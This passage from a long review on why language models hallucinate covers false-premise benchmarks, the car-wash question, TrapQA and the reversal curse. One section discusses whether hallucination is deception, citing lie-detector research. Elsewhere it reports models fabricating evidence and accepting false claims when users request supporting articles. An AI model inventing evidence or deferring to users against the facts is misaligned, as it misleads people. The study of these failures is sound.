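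Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They use Kalai and Vempala's original framework, where a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Within this framework, more training data would not help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

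This result depends on two strong assumptions: that true statements are very rare among all possible statements, and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Under those conditions, almost anything new a model writes will be false. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for the question of who was president in 1492. Even if neither sentence appeared in the training text, other facts in it would make "Columbus was never president of the United States" far more likely to be true than "Columbus was president in 1492".

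Another objection is that the theory overemphasizes uncertainty. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that better calibration and declining to answer more often can help, but do not correct errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. This seems right, and it matters for errors of association such as GPT-J's claim that Google owns Bell Labs, because a model that has strongly learned a wrong association may not be uncertain about it.

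Naboulsi (2026) objects in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions about well-known, obscure or nonexistent sources. A model probably can't recall a correct citation for an obscure or nonexistent source, but only the obscure source has one. The rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training.

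The tuned models invented more citations, but they also cited more sources and so had more chances to invent one. The result therefore does not rule out pretraining as the main problem. The extra fabrication was not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted it, so the experiment did not settle which cause matters more.

### Guessing, lying or matching patterns

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, argues that calling these errors "hallucinations" makes ordinary guessing sound like madness. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison", and such guesses would occasionally earn a point. Most people are too embarrassed to guess like this on an essay question, but a language model has no such embarrassment.

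Alexander bases this on the idea that training rewards right guesses and does not penalize wrong ones. The second part is not quite accurate for pretraining. If a model gives Edison a probability of 99% and the text has Eli Whitney, its loss is at least 4.6, far more than if it had spread its probability over several inventors, including Whitney. The model gives a single confident name only when decoding selects one from these probabilities.

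Alexander first wanted to call the errors lies because "the model activates features related to deception" while it hallucinates. Friends talked him out of it because a model that answers "John Smith" has no better answer to hide. He still maintains that the model registers how unlikely its guess is to be right.

Alexander doesn't name the study behind the remark about deception, but it is probably *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). In an earlier post about that paper, *The Road To Honest AI*, he made the same claim more strongly, writing of hallucinating models, "Turns out they're lying".

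Zou and colleagues instructed chat models to be honest or dishonest about true statements and compared the models' internal vectors. They used the difference as a measure of honesty, which correctly identified the instruction a model had received in over 90% of new examples. They then built a lie detector by adding up this measure over the middle 20 layers. They report that the detector also reacted to hallucinations, but they give no rate for this when they introduce it, and they leave a comprehensive evaluation to later research.

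An example from Zou and colleagues shows why their result is hard to interpret. A model playing a student truthfully told a teacher that its grade was a D-, and the detector still reacted slightly at the point where the model gave "D" a probability of 39.8% and "C" 37.3%. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of potential dishonesty, but the detector might simply react when two answers are almost equally likely. It also reacted to phrases that only discussed the consequences of lying. If it detects uncertainty or the topic of lying, a reaction during a hallucination is weak evidence of deception. The detector also came from chat models instructed to be honest or dishonest, so its results are of little use for understanding base models.

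Later work separates hallucination from deception more carefully. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) says that most earlier research confuses hallucination with intentional deception. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes having the relevant knowledge from expressing it, and treats hallucination and deception as different internal failures that can produce the same output. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the results of earlier lie detector tests as discouraging, partly because the detectors did not generalize from one type of lie to another.

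There is better evidence for the weaker claim that a model can contain information about whether it is likely to know something. Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals for known and unknown names, including in base models. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained in reasoning. The best single feature scored 0.814 at separating known from unknown names, where 0.5 is chance. Such signals don't require awareness or any intention to mislead.

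Others regard the errors as a sign that language models match patterns without any notion of truth. Mohsin and colleagues argue similarly that training on likely text rewards local coherence over logical inference. Some results fit this view well, such as the counting program that matched GPT-J's score and the models that barely distinguished "is" from "is not" after training on plain statements. But probes can separate many true statements from false ones using a model's internal vectors, so the models contain at least some information related to truth. The pattern-matching view is more convincing as a description of how some answers arise than as a claim about everything a model can represent.

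The theorem doesn't favor either side. Kalai and colleagues stress that it applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whether or not it works one word at a time. Even a system that understood the world very well would have to guess the birthdays missing from its training text if it had to produce birthdays as often as people do. So the fact that a model hallucinates doesn't show that it lacks a notion of truth.

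"Guess" describes the invented birthdays well, but it fits the 1492 answer less clearly. If a base model has stored the date of the country's founding, "Columbus" is its best guess about which words come next, not about history. The model's internal signals also probably would not mark the answer as a guess, because errors made by association closely resemble correct recall inside the network. Comparing these signals when a base model names Jefferson for 1801 and Columbus for 1492 would test this directly, but no published study seems to have made that comparison.

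## Questions that assume something false

The question "Who was president of the United States in 1492?" assumes that somebody was. Linguists call this a presupposition, which is something a speaker treats as already agreed without stating it. Answering with a name means accepting the presupposition. The question "Did the United States have a president in 1492?" mentions the same idea without assuming it, so the answer can simply be "no".

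To answer the original question well, a model has to identify the presupposition, determine that it is false, and deny it instead of supplying a name. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) follows S. Jerrold Kaplan's 1978 proposal that an adequate answer to such a question denies the presupposition. Here that answer would be "The United States had no president in 1492."

### Easy questions that models got wrong

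Lacker's question about how many eyes the sun has was one of the examples that led Hu, Luo and colleagues to build FalseQA, which they describe in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023). Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with obviously false premises, such as "What's the most common color of human's wings?" They changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true. For instance, a request to list software developed by Edison became one about Bill Gates. The pairs were meant to stop models from recognizing false premises by a question's style.

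In a pilot test, Hu and colleagues asked several models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. Three large base models (Bloom, OPT and Jurassic-1) and a tuned GPT-3 all accepted that tigers lay eggs. But when the researchers asked "Do tigers lay eggs?", all four got it right. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the necessary knowledge and that the question had not "activated" it. (They write that every model answered the direct question correctly, but their own results include an exception. MACAW, a smaller model trained to answer questions, replied that tigers do lay eggs.)

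They then trained models to tell the two versions of a question apart, where guessing would score 50%. MACAW scored 86.6%, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version of OPT scored 73.7%. Three models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters passed 70% after training on only 256 pairs.

This supports the conclusion to some extent, because 256 pairs can't have taught a model the facts behind hundreds of unrelated test questions. But a model might instead learn to spot odd combinations of words, as Davis suspected of GPT-3. "Tigers' eggs" is a rare phrase, and correcting a false premise usually makes the wording more common too. The explanations that models learned to write are better evidence. After training, MACAW replied that "Tigers don't lay eggs, chickens do", which requires more than recognizing odd wording.

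Activation was also difficult in base models. With two or four pairs of examples in the prompt and no further training, Jurassic-1 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT scored only 52–57%. A tuned version of GPT-3 scored about 75%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find out what a model knows, so missing facts may have caused some of the remaining errors.

One of their categories covers requests for an item beyond the end of a list, such as the 50th largest province in China. Asking for the president in 1492, before the first one, is much the same mistake. The models generally did poorly on this category.

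Before training on false-premise questions, MACAW's answers pointed out the false premise in about 9% of such questions. Afterward, the model detected 88.8% of them, but it also labeled 12.6% of ordinary science questions as "tricky". When Hu and colleagues added some ordinary questions to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 1.4%, and the model still detected 85.6% of the false premises.

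### False premises in real questions

People sometimes ask questions based on misunderstandings. Yu and colleagues collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. About a quarter contained a false presupposition, which the researchers defined as one that the comment with the most votes pointed out as wrong. For example, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" wrongly assumes that power plants store current.

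The rate depends on where the questions come from. By the same definition, Yu and colleagues found false presuppositions in fewer than 5% of the queries in Natural Questions, the collection used to test GPT-2, probably because its creators filtered it heavily. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labeled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13%. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

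These figures complicate the toy model's assumption that a denial rarely follows a question. Corrections are common on the Reddit forum, so a base model can learn from such pages how people correct each other. But those corrections address mistakes that people actually make, and few adults think the United States had a president in 1492.

Yu and colleagues also measured how well people and trained classifiers could detect the false presuppositions. The score gives equal weight to questions with and without one:

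| Judge | Information available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 47.8 |
| Classifier | Question | 66.9 |
| Classifier | Question and Wikipedia passages | 66.3 |
| People | Question and web search | 70.9 |
| Classifier | Question and top comment | 75.6 |
| People | Question and top comment | 85.1 |

The Wikipedia passages did not help, mostly because the search failed to find text that addressed the mistake. People with web access did only slightly better than the classifiers. Some of their errors were disagreements about what a question assumes or whether that assumption matters. So the main difficulty here was judging whether the premise was true, whereas FalseQA's models often failed to use facts they had.

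In a small trial, Yu and colleagues asked a tuned GPT-3 a question about Newton's third law from the forum: if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, why don't the two cancel out? The question wrongly assumes that the two forces act on the same object, and none of GPT-3's answers identified that mistake.

The FreshQA test, from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), shows how quickly tuned models moved ahead of base models. A quarter of its 600 questions have false premises. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. A model got credit on these questions only if it pointed out the false premise.

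In April 2023, the base models T5 and PaLM caught the false premise in at most 1.6% of these questions, and larger versions did no better. GPT-4 caught it in 66.9% of them, and in 83.9% of those about knowledge from before 2022. Vu and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had probably trained its models to handle false premises. They also found that several models could reject a false premise when the prompt told them to check for one before answering. As with the "yo be real" prompts, though, that instruction is itself a hint that something may be wrong.

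### Attention heads that favor the premise

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, looked for the cause of these errors inside the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, a tuned model. To rule out missing information as the cause, they used only facts about which the model answered correctly when asked directly. They then put a false detail into a question about each fact. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, so they asked about his 1920 prize. On 4,004 such questions about movies, the larger model gave the true detail only 24.3% of the time.

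To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers added an incomplete sentence after each question that called for the true detail. They then compared three runs:

1. They ran the original question and saved the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and saved the outputs again.
3. They reran the original question with one head's output taken from the second run and all the others held at their values from the first.

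If the swap made the true detail more likely, that head had been interfering with recall. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had much larger effects than the rest. The ones the researchers examined attended mainly to nearby words and did not respond to the connection between the false detail and the subject.

Yuan and colleagues then set the output of these heads to zero at the tokens of the false detail. This affected only five heads in the smaller model and 15 or 20 in the larger one, or about 1% of the total. The percentage of answers containing the true detail rose by 20 to 35 points:

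| Model | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Prizes | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Movies | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Prizes | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Movies | 24.3% | 59.0% |

Silencing random heads in the smaller model made almost no difference on the movie questions, while silencing heads identified from the prize questions worked nearly as well as silencing those identified from the movie questions. This is good evidence that a false detail can disrupt a model's recall of a fact it has stored.

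Silencing these heads is not yet a practical remedy, because someone has to tell the program which words in the question are false. It also doesn't fully cover the 1492 case. Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the true detail, such as "1921", but nobody was president in 1492, so there is no true name to look for. We don't know whether silencing the same heads would make "There was no president" more likely.

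### Which false premises still get through

Leading assistants now almost always catch a blunt false premise about a famous person or date. This is partly an inference from earlier results, because the main 2026 benchmarks focus on harder premises and don't score famous dates separately. Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT already handled questions like theirs satisfactorily, and GPT-4 scored 83.9% on older facts in 2023. Leading assistants still have trouble with more obscure false premises.

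For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 names and terms that do not exist, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "entermolecule chemistry". They recombined parts of real names and kept only results that never appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens. They tested six tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models wrongly treated the invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, a question that assumes it exists.

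The same models thus accepted twice as many invented terms when the question assumed they were real. Error rates across all the questions varied widely by model, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that often declined to discuss invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones, so a low error rate may partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

The scoring is also strict, counting even a reasonable interpretation of an invented term as an error. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list of invented terms, but a doctor could reasonably take it to mean a skin reaction to the drug levamisole. Jung and Gonen also tested larger models on parts of the collection and report that even frontier models failed to decline some questions, especially when the wording assumed that the thing existed.

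Real technical terms can also disguise a false premise. BullshitBench v2, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, has 100 nonsense questions. Steel.dev counts 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one that asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings is due to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colors of its financial dashboards.

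Three AI models judge each response. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports how often various models from early 2026 and before clearly rejected the question:

| Model | Clear rejection |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

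Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and it made some models worse. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to find an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense.

A model can notice a problem with a question and still try to help, so these percentages don't exactly measure detection. In May 2026, *BullshitBench v2*, petergpt's page for the project, added results for GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. A critique on an independent blog, also called *BullshitBench v2*, found that about 6% of the responses scored as accepting nonsense contained explicit evidence that the model had noticed it. One of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-scoring model. Even so, the gap between 91% and 13% is too large for these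 issues to explain easily.

Claude models do worse on Anthropic's own false-premise test, which the company had recently made harder. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%.

Models are also less likely to reject a false premise when it is part of a larger task. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 true and false claims into requests of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that cites evidence for the claim. Averaged over all five strengths, models with reasoning turned on failed to reject 26–42% of the false claims, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 26% and GPT-5 Mini at 32%. When the request demanded an article, the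 range rose to 37–70%.

The averages include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so some failures must be due to ignorance or uncertainty about the claim. The increase for demands is more informative because the claims stay the same. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models take a request for supporting evidence as a sign that the user wants agreement. One could defend a model that writes a one-sided article on request, but some also made up evidence. The researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, and about 12% contained such fabrications, nearly always in response to a request for an article.

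### The cost of checking every premise

One possible solution is to have a model list a question's presuppositions and check each one before answering. Wang and colleagues tested methods of this kind on four benchmarks. The methods that caught more false premises usually also rejected more true ones.

Fact-checking was the weak point. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified presuppositions, so it only had to judge whether each was true. On questions about cancer, it rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts from a public database. With web search, it rejected 93.7% of the false presuppositions and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

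Even the better of these results would be a problem in ordinary use, where most questions have true premises. Suppose 13 of 100 questions contain a false premise, as in the chatbot sample, and each question needs one check. At the web-search rates, the model would catch about 12 of those 13 but wrongly object to about 21 of the other 87.

To compare the methods on a realistic mix of questions, Wang and colleagues scored responses to each type from 1 to 5 and combined the averages:

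overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

By this measure, asking the question with no special check worked best. But the formula counts an unnecessary correction the same as a missed false premise of equal severity. When someone asks about cancer treatment, a model that accepts a false premise could do far more harm than one that makes an unnecessary correction. Wang and colleagues also note that false premises may be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where many users lack background knowledge, which would make checking more worthwhile.

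## When a familiar answer overrides what the question says

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Unlike the question about the president in 1492, this one has a correct answer, and answering it requires no knowledge that a model could plausibly lack. But short distances are associated with walking in most text, and that association was often strong enough to determine the answer.

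### Walk or drive?

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 said walk. Over ten more attempts, five models said drive every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4) and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% said drive, about the same rate as GPT-5, which said drive in seven of the ten attempts.

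Some of the written reasons were odd. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still answered "walk". Perplexity's Sonar at first answered "drive", on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten attempts, it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

So a model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *The Model Says Walk* by changing one fact in a question so that the hidden requirement no longer applied. For instance, walking is fine if someone is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of original and changed questions, had people confirm the right choice in both versions, and tested ten models, most of them as they stood in July 2026.

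Claude Opus 4.6 met the requirement every time it applied, but wrongly acted on it in 18% of cases where it didn't apply, compared with 10% for the human raters. GPT-5.4 met the requirement in 92% of cases where it applied and wrongly acted on it in 31% of cases where it didn't. All ten models imposed an unnecessary requirement more often than they missed one that applied.

The models still did worst on requirements like the car wash's, where an object has to be present. They met these 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for other types. On average, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time when the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car. These variations are better evidence than the original question, which was famous by then and may have been in some models' training text.

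Li and colleagues also measured how the distance and the need for the car combine. They used seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly, and calculated

score = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A positive score means that the model favors walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. A model that applied the requirement strictly would favor driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, both scores fell with distance in much the same way, and the car wash lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, δ:

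car wash score ≈ coffee shop score + δ

Depending on the model, δ was between −2.0 and −10.1. Much as in the toy model of the 1492 question, a short distance adds points for walking, the car wash takes some away, and the answer depends on the total. In six of the seven models, the short distance outweighed the car wash, and the answer switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

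The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving to the car wash at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking in the first place, even to a coffee shop ten meters away. (In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, the same model said drive in one run out of ten.)

### Prompts that bring the car back in

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question 20 times with each of six prompts. With no added text, the model never answered "drive". Details about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised its score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%. Jo attributes this to the model having to state the goal before it reaches a conclusion. Once the text includes the goal of a clean car, "drive" becomes a more likely continuation.

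*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that this benefit shrank in longer prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same instructions alone. When the instructions were inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it answered correctly zero times out of 20 with one and six times out of 20 with the other. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there.

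Li and colleagues tried three other prompts on four models, using their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly helped a model tell the two versions apart, by about four points. When asked to list the necessary conditions first, GPT-5.4 met real requirements no more often, but it imposed needless ones more often. Jo's test had no version in which walking was right, so we can't tell how much of the improvement there was a general shift toward driving.

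A model can also point out the problem and still comply. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 impossible requests, such as using a lighter 50 meters under water, and added numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the most, 54.8%. GLM-5.1 rejected 27.1%, and in another 44.0% it recognized the problem but still complied. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept versions of each request that a strong model had already failed.

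### Separating ignorance from failure to use a fact

These models clearly have the information that a car wash needs a car, but a model that gets a historical question wrong may lack the information needed to answer it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026; not the group that built FalseQA) therefore tested the relevant facts separately in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their benchmark, TrapQA, has two parts, and the models had no web search in either.

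The first part, Scientist QA, contains 2,925 questions. The researchers compared Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists to find pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. One description fits both Albert Einstein and the mathematical physicist Edward Witten until it adds that this person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which makes Witten the answer.

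In separate conversations, the researchers asked two yes/no questions, whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. If a model answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein, it apparently had the facts and failed to use them.

The main test gave the models only the two names and the description, so guessing would produce 50% errors:

| Model | Reasoning | Errors | Errors when both probes were right | Share of all errors with both probes right |
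|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | Off | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | On | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
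| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal and GPT-5.2 slightly. Gemini did a little worse with more reasoning. Gemini was also used to help write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the other models' rates.

When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models could easily compare two people when given the facts, but had trouble when they had to recall the decisive fact and apply it in the same step.

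The last column suggests that about half of the errors, or more, were not due to ignorance, but that share is probably too high, because a model can get a yes/no question right by luck. A model that knows one of the two facts and guesses the other at random will get both probes right as often as it gets just one right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning made 107 errors on questions where it got exactly one probe right and 66 on questions where it got both right, so lucky guesses could account for all 66.

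They can't explain all the errors. With low reasoning, the same model made 266 errors where it got one probe right and 424 where it got both right, and Gemini made 16 and 57. So some of the errors seem to be failures to use a known fact, though fewer than the table implies.

In all eight configurations, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so a preference for famous names does not explain these errors. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for instance, was wrong on 8.20% of those questions and 13.52% of the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field. This is plausible, but they did not measure these links. Models may also have learned more about famous scientists, which would make those scientists easier to rule out.

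The errors were hard to detect from the model's stated confidence, which for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat averaged about 85 out of 100 whether it was right or wrong. Looking inside the network did not help much either. Hu and colleagues tried several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, including one modeled on Aiersilan's method, which had scored at least 0.904 on other sets of questions. It scored 0.646 on Scientist QA, where guessing would score 0.5. This fits the earlier finding by Cheang's team that errors of association look much like correct recall.

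The second part of TrapQA, Real-Life Constrained QA, describes the situation in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall an obscure fact. Each of its 500 questions offers two actions, one of which fits a common association but doesn't work in the case described. In one question, a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, while the payroll office only scans receipts. The user asks what to give payroll. The correct answer is a copy, but one model chose the original.

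DeepSeek V3.2 Chat got 36.4% of these questions wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 3.6%. The researchers tested each model at only one setting, so these results don't show whether more reasoning would help. Many of the questions are harder to follow than the car-wash question. One asks whether to drive a mower to a repair bay, where someone will read its serial plate and try a new key in its fuel cap. Hu and colleagues report no human score, so we don't know how many of these errors people would also make.

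### A theory of shortcuts

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with what they call a latent key-task model. A "key" is a feature of the prompt that suggests what to do, and a "task" is what the model then does. In the car-wash question, "50 meters" is a key for choosing transport by distance, and "car wash" is a key for working out what washing a car requires. Each pair of a key k and a task t forms a path to an answer. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is the sum over all paths:

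P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

The first factor is the weight the model gives to a path, and the second is the probability of the answer if the model follows that path. Before any prompt, each path has a starting weight, π(k, t), that reflects how common the path is in the training text.

Their example describes a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics "but did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the answer is Fermi. The shortcut path links special relativity to Einstein. The correct path uses the same words to rule him out. According to the theorem, the odds of the wrong answer are approximately

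P(Einstein | z) ÷ P(Fermi | z) ≳ [π(shortcut) ÷ π(correct)] × [P(Einstein | z; shortcut) ÷ P(Fermi | z; correct)] ≳ 1

The sign ≳ means "at least about". As an invented example, suppose the shortcut is nine times as common in the training text as the correct path, and each path leads to its own answer with equal confidence. The odds are then nine to one in favor of Einstein, so the model gives that name about 90% of the probability shared by the two names.

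This looks like a proof that frequent associations override what a question says. But most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. By the ordinary rules of probability, a prompt changes the odds between two paths like this:

odds after the prompt = starting odds × how much better the prompt fits one path than the other

The theorem assumes that the last factor is one, so the prompt leaves the odds between the two candidates unchanged. The paper defines the shortcut as the path with the higher starting weight, and assumes that it gives its answer at least as much probability as the correct path gives the correct answer. Together, these conditions make the shortcut's answer more likely than the correct one.

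The assumption also means that the words "did not formulate" have no effect on the odds, even though they are the evidence for Fermi. Changing them to "formulated" would make no difference. If this were true in general, a model would get every question wrong where the training text favored the wrong candidate. We don't know how many Scientist QA questions are like that, but even the worst configuration got 63% of all the questions right.

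Hu and colleagues say that the assumption describes cases where the two candidates rarely appear together in the training text, so the model has not learned how to choose between them. The example of Einstein and Fermi fits this description poorly, since histories of physics often mention both. They also give a weaker version of the result, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to some factor B. The shortcut is then sure to win if it starts with more than B² times the weight of the correct path. With B = 3, for instance, the prompt could triple the correct path's weight and cut the shortcut's to a third, so the shortcut would still win if it started with more than nine times the weight.

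That version is more reasonable, but it amounts to little more than the claim that a large enough initial preference for an answer outweighs limited evidence. Testing it would require measuring both the preference and the evidence, which the researchers acknowledge they could not do because the models and their training text are not public. A second theorem, that a model which prefers the wrong answer must differ from an ideal one by at least a certain amount, follows almost directly from the definitions.

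The distance measurements by Li and colleagues are more informative because they show how much a prompt shifts the balance between driving and walking. Adding δ to a score multiplies the odds, so a δ of −2.0 multiplied the odds of driving over walking by about seven, and a δ of −10.1 by about 24,000. The need for the car did affect those models' answers, sometimes greatly, but at short distances the effect was usually still too small to make driving the more likely answer.

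### Questions that leave out the year

When a question omits a date it needs, a model may fill one in by association. People usually take a month without a year to mean the most recent one. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a 2025 forum post, reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in its title, although Obama left office in January 2017. The model also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, and "Enslaved" when asked for the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June. All the prompts demanded a single word, and these answers usually had a probability close to 100%.

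The exact date could change a model's answer a lot. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100% when asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, but only 20% when the date was the 12th. December 7 is strongly associated with the Second World War because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on that day in 1941. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave "yes" about 50% on both days but much less on the 4th, which Pearl Harbor alone would not explain.

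Newer models seemed to do this more often. GPT-4.1 gave such answers more often than the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave the ordinary human answer even less often than GPT-4.1. But GPT-5 was also much more likely to give a reply such as "Unclear" or "Year?", which is arguably the best response. These comparisons are rough because they are based on few systematic tests.

On a charitable reading, the model is supplying a historical context that the user left out, and has made no mistake about Obama. One commenter pointed out that if "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" came from a history exam, Hitler would be a sensible guess. People also supply missing years. If someone asks who attacked America on September 11th, we assume they mean 2001. The prompts also left out the current date, which put the models at a disadvantage. Another commenter could not reproduce any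 of the answers with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's website, where the built-in instructions include the date.

An omitted exam context is a good explanation for "Hitler", but it works less well when the model has room to explain its answer. In a full sentence about Alabama, GPT-4.1 wrote that "in June, during the era of segregation", the Black population faced discrimination. It named a period, but the sentence still sounds as if June had something to do with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about the mammoths took the question to be about whether the species had ever lived through a December and didn't mention last December, which an omitted exam context explains poorly. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these questions with 2026 models.

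### Facts that work in only one direction

An older paper, *The Reversal Curse* (2023), also found that a model can't always produce facts it has learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, then gave it the parents' names and asked for their famous children. It named the parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but named the child only 33% of the time.

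Counts of how often the names appear together would predict the opposite. Nearly every page that mentions Pfeiffer also mentions Cruise, while most pages about Cruise don't mention her, so her name should be a strong clue to his. The learned association must therefore depend on the order of the names in the training text, or on which person the text is mainly about.

To test the effect of order, Berglund's team trained GPT-3 and Llama models further on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave Hawthorne's name no higher probability than a random name. But models could reverse the original statement when it was in the prompt, much as the models in Scientist QA did well once they had the profiles.

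Later work suggests that the problem depends heavily on the training text. In Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment with invented countries, it nearly disappeared when the text made the model connect the facts indirectly instead of stating them plainly. Larger models may still have the problem to some extent. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often failed Calderon and colleagues' recall test, which covers each fact in both directions, though some of those failures were in the original direction too.

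## How tuning teaches a model to correct or decline

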